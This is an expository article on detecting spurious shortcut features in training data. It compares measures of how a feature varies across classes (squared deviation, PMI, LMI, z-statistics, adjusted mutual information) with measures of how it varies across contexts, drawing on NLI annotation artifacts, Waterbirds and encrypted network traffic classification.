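# Detecting Spurious Shortcut Features in Training Data Through Variation Across Classes and Contexts

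## Shortcuts, and why a feature's changing association can expose them

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the species in a photograph or the topic of a news article. It learns from training data, a collection of inputs that are already labeled. A common failure is shortcut learning, in which the classifier comes to depend on a cue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. It therefore scores well only on inputs where that correlation holds.

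Terms vary between papers, so this section uses the following definitions. A feature is anything measurable in an input, such as a word, the background of an image, a field in a network packet, or the activation of a hidden unit in a neural network. A core feature is related to the label because of what the task is, so its association with the label should hold in new data. A spurious feature is associated with the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. It becomes a shortcut only when a trained model relies on it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction. A context, which many papers call an environment, is a part of the data with its own conditions of collection, such as one dataset, one hospital or one period.

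The standard image example is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds that was released with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, while in the test set the proportion is 50%. The bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is spurious, though the survey points out that these roles would be reversed if the task were to name the habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from those that sampling creates, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. A larger random sample of bird photographs would weaken the signature's correlation with waterbirds, but waterbirds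 would still tend to appear in front of water.

The text case comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral to it. SNLI is a large NLI dataset whose premises are image captions; its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), covers many genres. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the workers fell into habits. Negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, and words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. In the MultiNLI training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine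 a negation word with entailment.

Negation is less clearly spurious than a watery background, though. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, observe that swapping the director's name in a film review doesn't change the sentiment, whereas deleting "not" from a hypothesis can change the correct label. They describe a feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were absent, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Negation is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A good NLI model therefore has to read "not", but it shouldn't predict contradiction from "not" alone. Only the extra association that the workers' habit put into the data is spurious.

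### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is small. Each example contains only an input and a label, not an explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, so the model can learn any rule that lowers the error. On Waterbirds, the rule "water in the background means waterbird" is right 95% of the time. According to the survey, a large network may memorise the other 5% instead of using them to correct the rule.

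A network can ignore a core feature even when that feature predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues (2020) built a two-class dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each input joins a handwritten digit (0 or 1) to a photograph (a car or a truck), and either half is enough to determine the label. Their networks relied on the digit alone. Larger models, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference, and substituting another photograph did not change the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the experiment and does find networks that use the photograph, using an analysis that treats the top components of a network's spectrum as its most important features.

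This preference is usually called simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains it in terms of description length. On this account, a trained network resembles the shortest two-part description of the data, where one part states a rule and the other records the labels given that rule. A crude cue takes few bits to state but leaves errors to record. With few examples, the crude rule gives the shorter total description. As examples accumulate, the errors add up, and a more complex, more accurate rule starts to give a shorter one. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut. It can also lead the network to adopt a complicated cue that is no more reliable in new surroundings, and in that case less data is better.

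Theory papers from 2026 support a narrower claim, that gradient descent learns the spurious feature first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network throughout training on inputs with *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The label, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, is the XOR of the first two entries. It is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match, so neither entry predicts it alone. The spurious feature is the third entry, *x*₃, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and the opposite of the label in the rest.

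At first the network's weights on both features grow geometrically, but *x*₃ has a head start of roughly √*d*. Once the network classifies the majority by *x*₃ with a wide margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, and learning of the XOR feature stalls. After about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR in isolation, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as *d* grows. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so the minority vanishes as *d* grows. In simulations where λ was constant and large enough, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the spurious feature.

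Lim and colleagues get a similar ordering for linear networks trained on data that fall into Gaussian clusters. They work in the neural tangent kernel setting, which treats a very wide network as a fixed kernel method. Error along a kernel direction with eigenvalue κ decays as *e*^(−ηκ*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* is time, and larger clusters give directions with larger eigenvalues. If most examples carry the spurious feature, the network therefore learns it sooner and, provided the clusters have some spread, gives it more weight in the final output. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves early dominance in the same kernel setting for data with a few strong directions in noise, under a condition on the strength of the features and the imbalance of the data.

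Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, agree about which feature is learned first and also analyse the final outcome. They assume that the network already contains separate core and shortcut subnetworks, and conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset ends up favouring the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train on random batches, but prove that the network ends up favouring the shortcut when the minority vanishes. The early order of learning therefore looks fairly well established under these idealisations, but the final outcome depends on which assumptions a real dataset matches more closely.

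There is also some doubt about what networks are biased towards. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour the most frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent because of nature or data collection. The result of Lim and colleagues is compatible with that, since cluster size drives the speed there.

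### Why a held-out split cannot reveal them

Classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the data set aside before training. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because the held-out data comes from the same source and a shortcut cue predicts the label there just as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with images of stars and moons. Shape separates the two classes, but so do the number of white pixels and the position in the frame, in both the training and held-out data. A standard network learned to use position. All three rules score equally well on the held-out data, but the pixel-counting rule fails on a test set with random object sizes.

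Gururangan and colleagues showed how well shortcuts can work in NLI by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. DIIN, the strongest of three full NLI models they retrained, scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right (the easy part) and 72.7% on those it got wrong (the hard part).

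McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set, HANS, in which the two sentences of each pair share their words whether or not one entails the other. Joshi and colleagues trained BERT-base, an early language model, on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where it classified 99.2% of the entailment pairs correctly but only 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs. On non-entailment pairs with high word overlap from MNLI's own development set, it scored 82.5%. They caution that some of the gap may come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low score on a challenge set does not measure one shortcut alone.

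In a more recent case, the held-out score favoured the worse model. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function from numerical descriptors of that function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change how the algorithms perform. A model using all the descriptors reached an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model using only descriptors that stretching does not alter scored 0.45 on both.

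### Variation across classes and variation across contexts

For a feature *f*, a label *y* and a context *e*, let *P*ₑ(*y* | *f*) be the share of examples containing *f* in *e* that have label *y*. Cross-class variation is how much this share differs between labels within one context, and it measures whether the feature is predictive. Cross-context variation is how much the share for a given label differs between contexts, and it measures whether the prediction is stable.

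Core features also predict the label, so high variation across classes does not by itself show that a feature is spurious. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. In response, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example "the pizza was amazing". Among reviewers who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Some reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly any reviewers would use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" may flip it. Eisenstein concludes that predictiveness is necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense, and telling the two words apart requires knowledge of the task.

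*FiLoRA* (2026) reports the same overlap in measured data. In RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions, surface features of the image carried about as much information about the label as the facial expressions did. In MM-IMDb, a set of films with genre labels, some mainly spurious features carried more information about the label than several core ones did.

Ranking single features by their variation across classes can also miss the core rule. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR data, *x*₁ and *x*₂ together determine the label, but each alone has the same distribution in every class, so the ranking would put the shortcut first.

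Variation across contexts is more closely tied to what makes a shortcut a problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In its example, most cows are photographed on green pasture, but the proportion differs between sets of photographs. According to Eisenstein, we can expect such variation in language because frequencies, such as how often people praise pizza, shift between domains more readily than the meanings of words do. For example, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation in NLI is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

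Some papers define spurious features by this change. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features as those for which it differs. Under the task-based definition above, a changing association is only evidence that a feature is spurious, and a spurious feature can lack it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that one family of methods assumes the spurious correlations vary across the available contexts while the task-relevant ones stay the same. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) says only that stable correlations are more likely to be the true ones.

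MultiNLI shows how the assumption can fail. Its second test set contains genres that are not in the training data, but its hypotheses were written in the same way, so the cues remained. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was given only the hypotheses, scored 53.9% on the ordinary test set and 52.3% on the second.

### An example with two sources

The table gives invented counts for an NLI task with two sources, A and B. Each source has 1,000 examples of every label, so differences in class size don't affect the counts. Each cell shows the number of examples that contain the feature. A "matching paraphrase" means the hypothesis restates part of the premise in other words. It is the core feature here because it is directly relevant to entailment.

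| Feature | A: entailment | A: neutral | A: contradiction | B: entailment | B: neutral | B: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 20 | 40 | 240 | 90 | 95 | 115 |
| matching paraphrase | 240 | 40 | 20 | 235 | 45 | 20 |
| "the" | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| "zebra" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One can think of A as a crowdsourced set whose writers habitually used "not" to write contradictions, and of B as text from people with no such assignment. In A, the counts for "not" and for the paraphrase are equally uneven across labels, but in opposite directions, so a score that measures only unevenness treats them alike. The two differ in B, where the paraphrase keeps almost the same counts while "not" is spread more evenly, with a slight lean towards contradiction, as a word with some real relevance to that label might be.

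The last two rows show words that careless scoring could misjudge. "The" appears everywhere and predicts nothing. "Zebra" looks like a perfect sign of contradiction in A, but this is based on only three examples, and the word doesn't appear in B, so we can't compare the two.

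## Ranking features by how unevenly they predict the classes

A search for shortcuts can start with a single dataset, before anyone trains a model. The analyst lists candidate features, counts how many examples of each label contain each feature, and uses the counts to score how unevenly each feature is distributed across the labels. After discounting scores that chance could produce, the analyst reviews the highest-scoring features and decides which have no legitimate reason to predict the label. Core features also score high, so this decision requires knowledge of the task.

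Candidates can include features other than words. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) scores single words and word pairs, as well as the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, the word overlap between the two sentences, and the predictions of a model given only the hypothesis. Those predictions are useful because they combine many weak cues into one feature.

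### Squared deviation from an even split

The simplest score measures how far a feature's examples are from an even split over the labels. With *K* labels it is

*S*(*f*) = (1/*K*) Σ (*P*(*y* | *f*) − 1/*K*)²

where the sum runs over the labels. The score is 0 for a perfectly even split. It reaches its maximum, (*K* − 1)/*K*², when all the examples have one label, which for three labels is 0.222. An even split is a sensible baseline only if the labels are equally common, as they are in the two-source example above. Otherwise the overall share of each label should replace 1/*K*.

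In source A, "not" occurs in 20 entailment, 40 neutral and 240 contradiction examples, so its shares are 0.067, 0.133 and 0.8. These differ from 1/3 by −0.267, −0.2 and 0.467, and the average of the squared differences, 0.110, is its score. The matching paraphrase has the same shares in reverse order, so it also scores 0.110. "The" scores 0. "Zebra" has the highest score, 0.222, but occurs in only three examples.

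Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, use essentially this score in a profiling tool called ICQ ("I-See-Cue"). Their formula takes the mean squared difference between the label counts and the average count, which equals *S*(*f*) multiplied by the square of the feature's total count. As written, the formula would give "not" a score of 9,867 and "zebra" a score of 2. But their published scores never exceed 14%, which suggests that they used each label's share of the feature's total count rather than the raw counts.

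ICQ then divides the score by exp(*J*), where *J* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the feature's label distribution differs between the training and test data. With natural logarithms, *J* ranges from 0 for identical distributions to at most ln 2, so the division can at most halve a score. This favours features whose label distributions are similar in both splits. But both splits usually come from the same source, so the division doesn't test whether a feature would still predict the label in another context.

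Huang and Zhu ran ICQ on ten datasets, excluding features that occurred fewer than five times. They scored words as well as broader features such as negation, tense, sentiment and typing errors. The top two cues in SNLI were "sleeping" (13.95%) and "no" (13.33%), and the top five in MNLI were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything". In RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the top three were "above", "b" and "c", which probably come from answers that refer to other answers. In QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, the top three were "dioxide", "denver" and "kilometre", which are harder to explain.

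A short list of the top-ranked cues can understate a dataset's shortcut problem. SWAG, a set of multiple-choice sentence completions, had more cues than the other nine datasets combined, but its top five cues looked unremarkable. When Huang and Zhu gave the language model BERT only the endings, without the context, it still chose correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Allowing for how often a feature occurs

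Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), defined as log [*P*(*y* | *f*) / *P*(*y*)]. PMI is positive when a label is more common among the examples with the feature than in the data as a whole. If the labels are balanced, *P*(*y*) is the same for every label, so PMI ranks features by *P*(*y* | *f*) alone. A word that occurs only once then gets the highest possible score. Analysts usually avoid this by ignoring words below some minimum count, but as *Competency Problems* points out, the cutoff is arbitrary.

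Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint probability of the feature and the label:

LMI(*f*, *y*) = *P*(*f*, *y*) log [*P*(*y* | *f*) / *P*(*y*)]

*AmbiFC* (2021) applies LMI to word pairs in fact-checking claims and credits the measure to work by Evert from 2005. Figures in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) show how LMI differs from PMI. In the training claims of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, 83% of the claims with "did not" have the same label, compared with 90% of those with "yet to". PMI would rank "yet to" higher, but LMI gives "did not" about twice the score (1,478 millionths against 721) because it is much more common.

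The z-statistic, which *Competency Problems* proposes for this purpose, compares the deviation with the random variation to expect at a given count:

*z* = (*P*(*y* | *f*) − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples containing the feature, and *p*₀ is the share of them that would have the label if the feature and label were unassociated, which is 1/3 in this example. For "not" and contradiction, the deviation is 0.467 and the expected variation is √(0.222/300) = 0.027, so *z* is 17.1. "Zebra" deviates more, by 0.667, but it appears in only three examples, so the expected variation is 0.272 and *z* is 2.4.

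PMI, LMI and the z-statistic score one feature against one label. Ordinary mutual information adds up the dependence over all the values of a feature *X* and all the labels *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

This suits something like an IP address, which can take many values. Unfortunately, features with many values also share information with the labels by accident. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the average value that random shuffling of the labels would give, E[*I*], and rescales the result using the entropies *H* of the feature and the label:

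AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)} − E[*I*])

A serial number that is different in every example shows why the subtraction matters. It determines the label perfectly within the dataset, so its mutual information with the label is as high as possible. But shuffling the labels doesn't change that value, so the serial number's AMI is 0.

The next table gives all five scores in source A. PMI, LMI and *z* are for the label that the feature favours. Logarithms are natural, and for AMI each feature is either present or absent.

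| Feature | Squared deviation | PMI | LMI | *z* | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.110 | 0.88 | 0.070 | 17.1 | 0.048 |
| matching paraphrase | 0.110 | 0.88 | 0.070 | 17.1 | 0.048 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| "zebra" | 0.222 | 1.10 | 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.001 |

LMI, *z* and AMI all put "zebra" far below "not". None of the five separates "not" from the paraphrase.

Frequency is not always a good guide to which features are spurious. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) uses it to find spurious words to plant in text, so that models trained on the text without permission learn little of use. The score subtracts a penalty for frequency from PMI, on the grounds that genuine sentiment words such as "good" are common in film reviews while spurious ones such as "Nolan" are rarer. That may work for film reviews, but in crowdsourced NLI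 data, "not" is common and still carries a spurious association.

### Chance associations and multiple testing

Tested alone, "zebra" looks significant. The normal approximation behind the z-statistic gives a probability of 0.007 for a value of 2.4 or more, but the approximation is poor for three examples. If the word is unrelated to the label, each example is labeled contradiction with probability 1/3, so the exact probability that all three are is 1/27, or 0.037. But vocabularies contain many rare words. Among 5,000 unrelated words that occur three times each, we should expect about 185 to occur only under contradiction by chance, and about 556 to occur only under contradiction or any other single label.

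Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, derive a general version for two classes. Suppose *V* words have no relation to the class, and each makes up at most a share *p* of a text collection of *D* words. Let γ be the threshold for the log-ratio of a word's frequencies in the two classes. The expected number of words that exceed it in favour of a given class is at least

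*V*(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/*D*)(1/*p* − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 20,000 such words, a million words of text, *p* = 1/10,000 and γ = 0.2, at least 455 words would seem to be 22% or more too frequent in that class. More text makes σ smaller, so these accidental associations fade as the dataset grows.

The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. *Competency Problems* applies it to the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI at a level of 0.01. To be flagged, a word then needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no association) below 0.00000036, or a *z* of about 5. This threshold would easily flag "not" but would exclude "zebra". The correction keeps the probability of even one false flag below 1%, but it also discards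 many weaker, real associations.

False discovery control is less strict than trying to avoid every false flag. It limits the expected share of flags that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. Suppose an analyst tests ten words and gets p-values of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.037, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, where the 0.037 is for "zebra".

- With no correction and a limit of 0.05, five words pass, including "zebra".
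- Bonferroni lowers the limit to 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two words pass.
- Benjamini–Hochberg gives the *k*-th smallest p-value a limit of *k* × 0.005, so the limits run 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. The last p-value within its limit is the fourth (0.018 against 0.020). The first four words pass, and "zebra" doesn't.

On average, at most 5% of the words flagged this way will be chance findings. This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and words that tend to appear together may not satisfy this exactly. This method is usually the better choice for a first screening, because a false flag means one more check, while the analyst may never re-examine a shortcut discarded at this stage.

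Neither correction does anything about "not", whose association with contradiction is perfectly real in source A.

### The premise that no single word should predict the label

These measures all compare features against a baseline of no association with the label. *Competency Problems* gives a reason for that baseline. It defines a competency problem as one where *P*(*y* | *f*) is uniform for every single feature *f*, and all the information about the label lies in how features combine. The paper argues that language understanding is such a problem, because context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge by that word alone.

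On this view, real datasets depart from the even split because people collect them in a biased way. The paper models the bias as rejection. Imagine someone drawing examples from a perfectly balanced pool with two labels, 0 and 1. Whenever a drawn example contains the feature and has label 0, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws again. For every example with the feature and label 1 that survives, 1 − *r* examples with the feature and label 0 survive on average. The share of label 1 among the examples with the feature is therefore

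1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

which rises from 0.5 when *r* is 0 to 1 when *r* is 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share. It only makes the departure easier to detect, unlike the chance associations of Kuleshov and colleagues, which fade. With *r* = 0.1 the share is 0.526. At 100 examples that gives a *z* of 0.5, which nobody would notice, and at 10,000 examples a *z* of 5.3.

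The test therefore flags far more words in SNLI than a ranking by PMI would suggest, including some very ordinary ones. "For" and "to" have the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Such words are only slightly associated with a label, but they occur very often. A large *z* shows that a slight association is real, but not whether it matters.

*Competency Problems* offers some evidence that a word's *z* is related to what a trained model predicts. For each label, it compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. A model trained on SNLI received each word once as a premise with an empty hypothesis and once as a hypothesis with an empty premise. The average predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-*z* words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral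 and 12.5 for contradiction. With RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the paper acknowledges, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

The premise has drawn several objections, and one example comes from the paper's own data. The task is to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Among the verb-preposition pairs the paper scores, "have" with "of" almost perfectly predicts attachment to the noun. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this is not an artifact, because English allows almost no other attachment for that pair.

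Eisenstein works out what an even split would require in a simple set of restaurant reviews, each made up of a food ("the pizza"), a verb that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). For none of the three parts to predict the sentiment on its own, reviewers have to like all foods equally, positive and negative reviews have to use negation equally often, and exactly half of the reviews have to contain a negation. Real text won't satisfy the last condition, and a richer grammar adds more conditions. Even in a balanced set, the sentiment would still depend on both the verb and the adjective, so an even split doesn't show that a word is irrelevant.

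Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words across the labels would not remove the shortcuts. Their toy training set has four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from. They also argue that some associations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader can reasonably assume this until the text indicates otherwise.

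Joshi and colleagues add that an even split is the wrong target for a word like "not", on which the label really does depend.

Much of this disagreement is about purpose. *Competency Problems* accepts that "amazing" helps a system classify film reviews accurately and objects to the word only when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The even split is a reasonable target for someone building a hard test of understanding. It also works as a neutral baseline for measurement. Wu and colleagues use it that way, but they first choose features they consider independent of the task, then filter the data by those features' z-statistics. The even split fails as a definition of "spurious" because it would classify the matching paraphrase in source A as spurious along with "not".

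### Inspecting the list: the case of network traffic

Someone therefore has to check how each top feature came to predict its label. Knowing who produced the data can help. For *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian NLI dataset, laypeople wrote some of the examples and experts wrote others. In the lay data, the three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were all negations, while in the expert data only one of the top three was. Negation meant the same thing to both groups, so much of the difference probably comes from how they wrote their examples.

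Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, turn this inspection into a procedure for encrypted network traffic. A classifier in this field has to identify which application or malware family produced the traffic, but it can't read the contents of the packets, so it depends on headers and timing. Many header fields reflect where and when the data was recorded. The tool, BiasSeeker, covers 19 public datasets for three tasks: classifying traffic inside virtual private networks (VPNs), malware traffic, and traffic from encrypted applications.

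BiasSeeker extracts every field from each packet with a standard packet analyser and converts the fields to numbers. It drops fields that are constant or trivial, such as the frame number, and ranks the rest by their AMI with the label. The ranking needs no trained model. An analyst then sorts the top fields into three categories, each with its own check.

| Category | Typical fields | Reason for suspicion | Check |
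|---|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, requested server name | Dataset builders often use them to assign the labels | Knowledge of how the labels came about |
| Relative artifacts | TCP sequence and acknowledgment numbers, timestamps | The absolute value can identify a host or session | Fall in AMI after conversion to relative values |
| Task-agnostic fields | TCP window size, time to live, checksums | They depend on network conditions or packet handling, not on the application | Divergence between datasets |

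Shortcuts may not appear near the top of the ranking, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they should. They justify the ranking by noting that a model can exploit a field only if the field and the label are dependent. But dependence requires only that the mutual information be above zero, which does not guarantee a place in the top ten. Two fields can also reveal the label jointly when neither does so alone, as in the XOR example of the previous section.

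The top-ranked features look plausible. IP addresses and ports ranked high in all three tasks, and for malware, so did the receiving device's hardware address and the TCP window size. For encrypted applications, the top features were a mixture that included sequence numbers and timestamps.

For the relative artifacts, Wang and colleagues compute AMI(*X*, *Y*) − AMI(*X*_rel, *Y*), where *X*_rel is the field after conversion to relative values. A raw TCP timestamp, for example, depends on when the connection started, but the difference between two timestamps gives the time between packets, which may be characteristic of an application. If AMI falls sharply after conversion, much of the association came from the absolute value. AMI fell most for timestamps in malware traffic. In VPN traffic, sequence and acknowledgment numbers had about the same AMI before and after conversion, so Wang and colleagues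 do not count them as strong shortcuts there.

The check on task-agnostic fields goes beyond a single dataset. It takes the distribution of a field within each class in one dataset, compares it with the distribution for the same class in another, and averages over the classes *C*:

KL_avg(*X*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ KL(*P*₁(*x* | *y*) ‖ *P*₂(*x* | *y*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. The example uses two recordings of the same applications, one on a stable 100 Mbps network and one on a 10 Mbps network with delays of about 200 milliseconds and 2.5% to 5% packet loss. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size (the amount of data a device is ready to receive), 0.53 for TCP flags, 0.06 for TCP length and 0.05 for IP length.

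This is good evidence that the window size depends on the network. It is less direct evidence about the labels, because the formula measures change in the field within each class, not change in *P*ₑ(*y* | *f*). If the poor network shifted every application's window size by the same amount, the divergence would be high even though the differences between applications remained. A classifier that had learned the absolute values would still fail.

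Finally, Wang and colleagues hid suspect fields from two classifiers, a pretrained network called NetMamba and a decision tree, using two datasets per task. They hid a field by replacing its values with zeros, relative values or random values, and averaged accuracy over three samples of the data. The table shows some of NetMamba's accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports zeroed | Server name zeroed | Window size zeroed |
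|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (applications) | 98.9 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1 | 28.7 | 37.9 | 40.6 |

Zeroing the addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both NetMamba and the decision tree on all six datasets, by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. Wang and colleagues report an equally consistent loss for the server name, but in their own figures NetMamba improved on three of the six datasets without it. Zeroing the window size, the field with the high divergence, made little difference outside CrossNet2021. The largest loss from a relative artifact was on SurfsharkVPN, where NetMamba fell from 96.2% to 85.7% without sequence and acknowledgment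 numbers. The decision tree lost only 1.4 points there, so how much a field matters depends on the classifier as well as the data.

Wang and colleagues don't recommend deleting every field on the list. The requested server name, for instance, may be a legitimate clue to which application is running but a fragile clue to malware, because malware makers can change it. Even IP addresses can be useful in an industrial network where they never change.

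The accuracies don't show which fields to keep, because the test data in each case is a random tenth of the same dataset. A fall in accuracy when a field is hidden shows that the classifier used that field, but hiding a core field would also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that BiasSeeker improves transfer to new conditions, but they did not train a classifier on one of these datasets and test it on another.

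## Comparing a feature's association across datasets and other contexts

In source A of the invented NLI example, "not" and the matching paraphrase tied on every measure of cross-class variation. Source B breaks the tie. For each feature, the analyst takes the label that it favours in A, finds that label's share among the examples with the feature in each source, and computes the variance of the share over the *E* contexts:

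*V*(*f*) = (1/*E*) Σ (*P*ₑ(*y* | *f*) − *m*)²

where *m* is the average share.

| Feature and label | Share in A | Share in B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", contradiction | 240/300 = 0.80 | 115/300 = 0.38 | 0.043 |
| matching paraphrase, entailment | 240/300 = 0.80 | 235/300 = 0.78 | 0.00007 |

The variance for "not" is about 600 times that of the paraphrase. Some variance is due to chance. If a feature's true share were 0.80 in both sources and it occurred 300 times in each, the variance would still average about 0.0003, so the paraphrase shows no sign of instability. If the feature occurred only ten times in each source, the variance would average 0.008, over 100 times that of the paraphrase, even though its true share was the same in both. Rare features therefore need a minimum count or a comparison with the variance expected by chance.

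The sources also need similar label proportions. Suppose a source C had the same writing habits as A but only a quarter as many entailment examples. The paraphrase would occur in 60 entailment, 40 neutral and 20 contradiction examples, so its share for entailment would be 0.50, even though its rate within each label is the same as in A. Weighting the examples so that each label counts equally brings the share back to 0.80.

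### Choosing the contexts

Comparing contexts is most useful when the spurious associations vary between them and the core associations stay the same. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) argues that the inputs and labels of a single pooled dataset can't show which associations are reliable, and that the choice of contexts supplies the missing information. Each way of choosing contexts relies on an assumption about how the data was produced.

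| Contexts | Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate datasets for one task | The labels mean the same thing, but the collectors had different habits | The collectors used the same procedure and created the same shortcut |
| Sites, such as hospitals | Equipment and routines differ, but the standard for labeling doesn't | One site applies a label more strictly |
| Periods | Irrelevant conditions drift while the task stays the same | The cue stays constant throughout the record |
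| Clusters of similar inputs | The clusters differ mainly in a spurious feature | The clusters follow a core feature or the label |
| A model's correct and incorrect predictions | The errors come from a shortcut | The errors come from exceptions to a core feature, or from wrong labels |

A random split hides shortcuts because it leaves a feature's share nearly the same in each part. For example, dividing source A into random halves gives "not" a share of about 0.80 in both, and its variance averages 0.0005 instead of 0.043.

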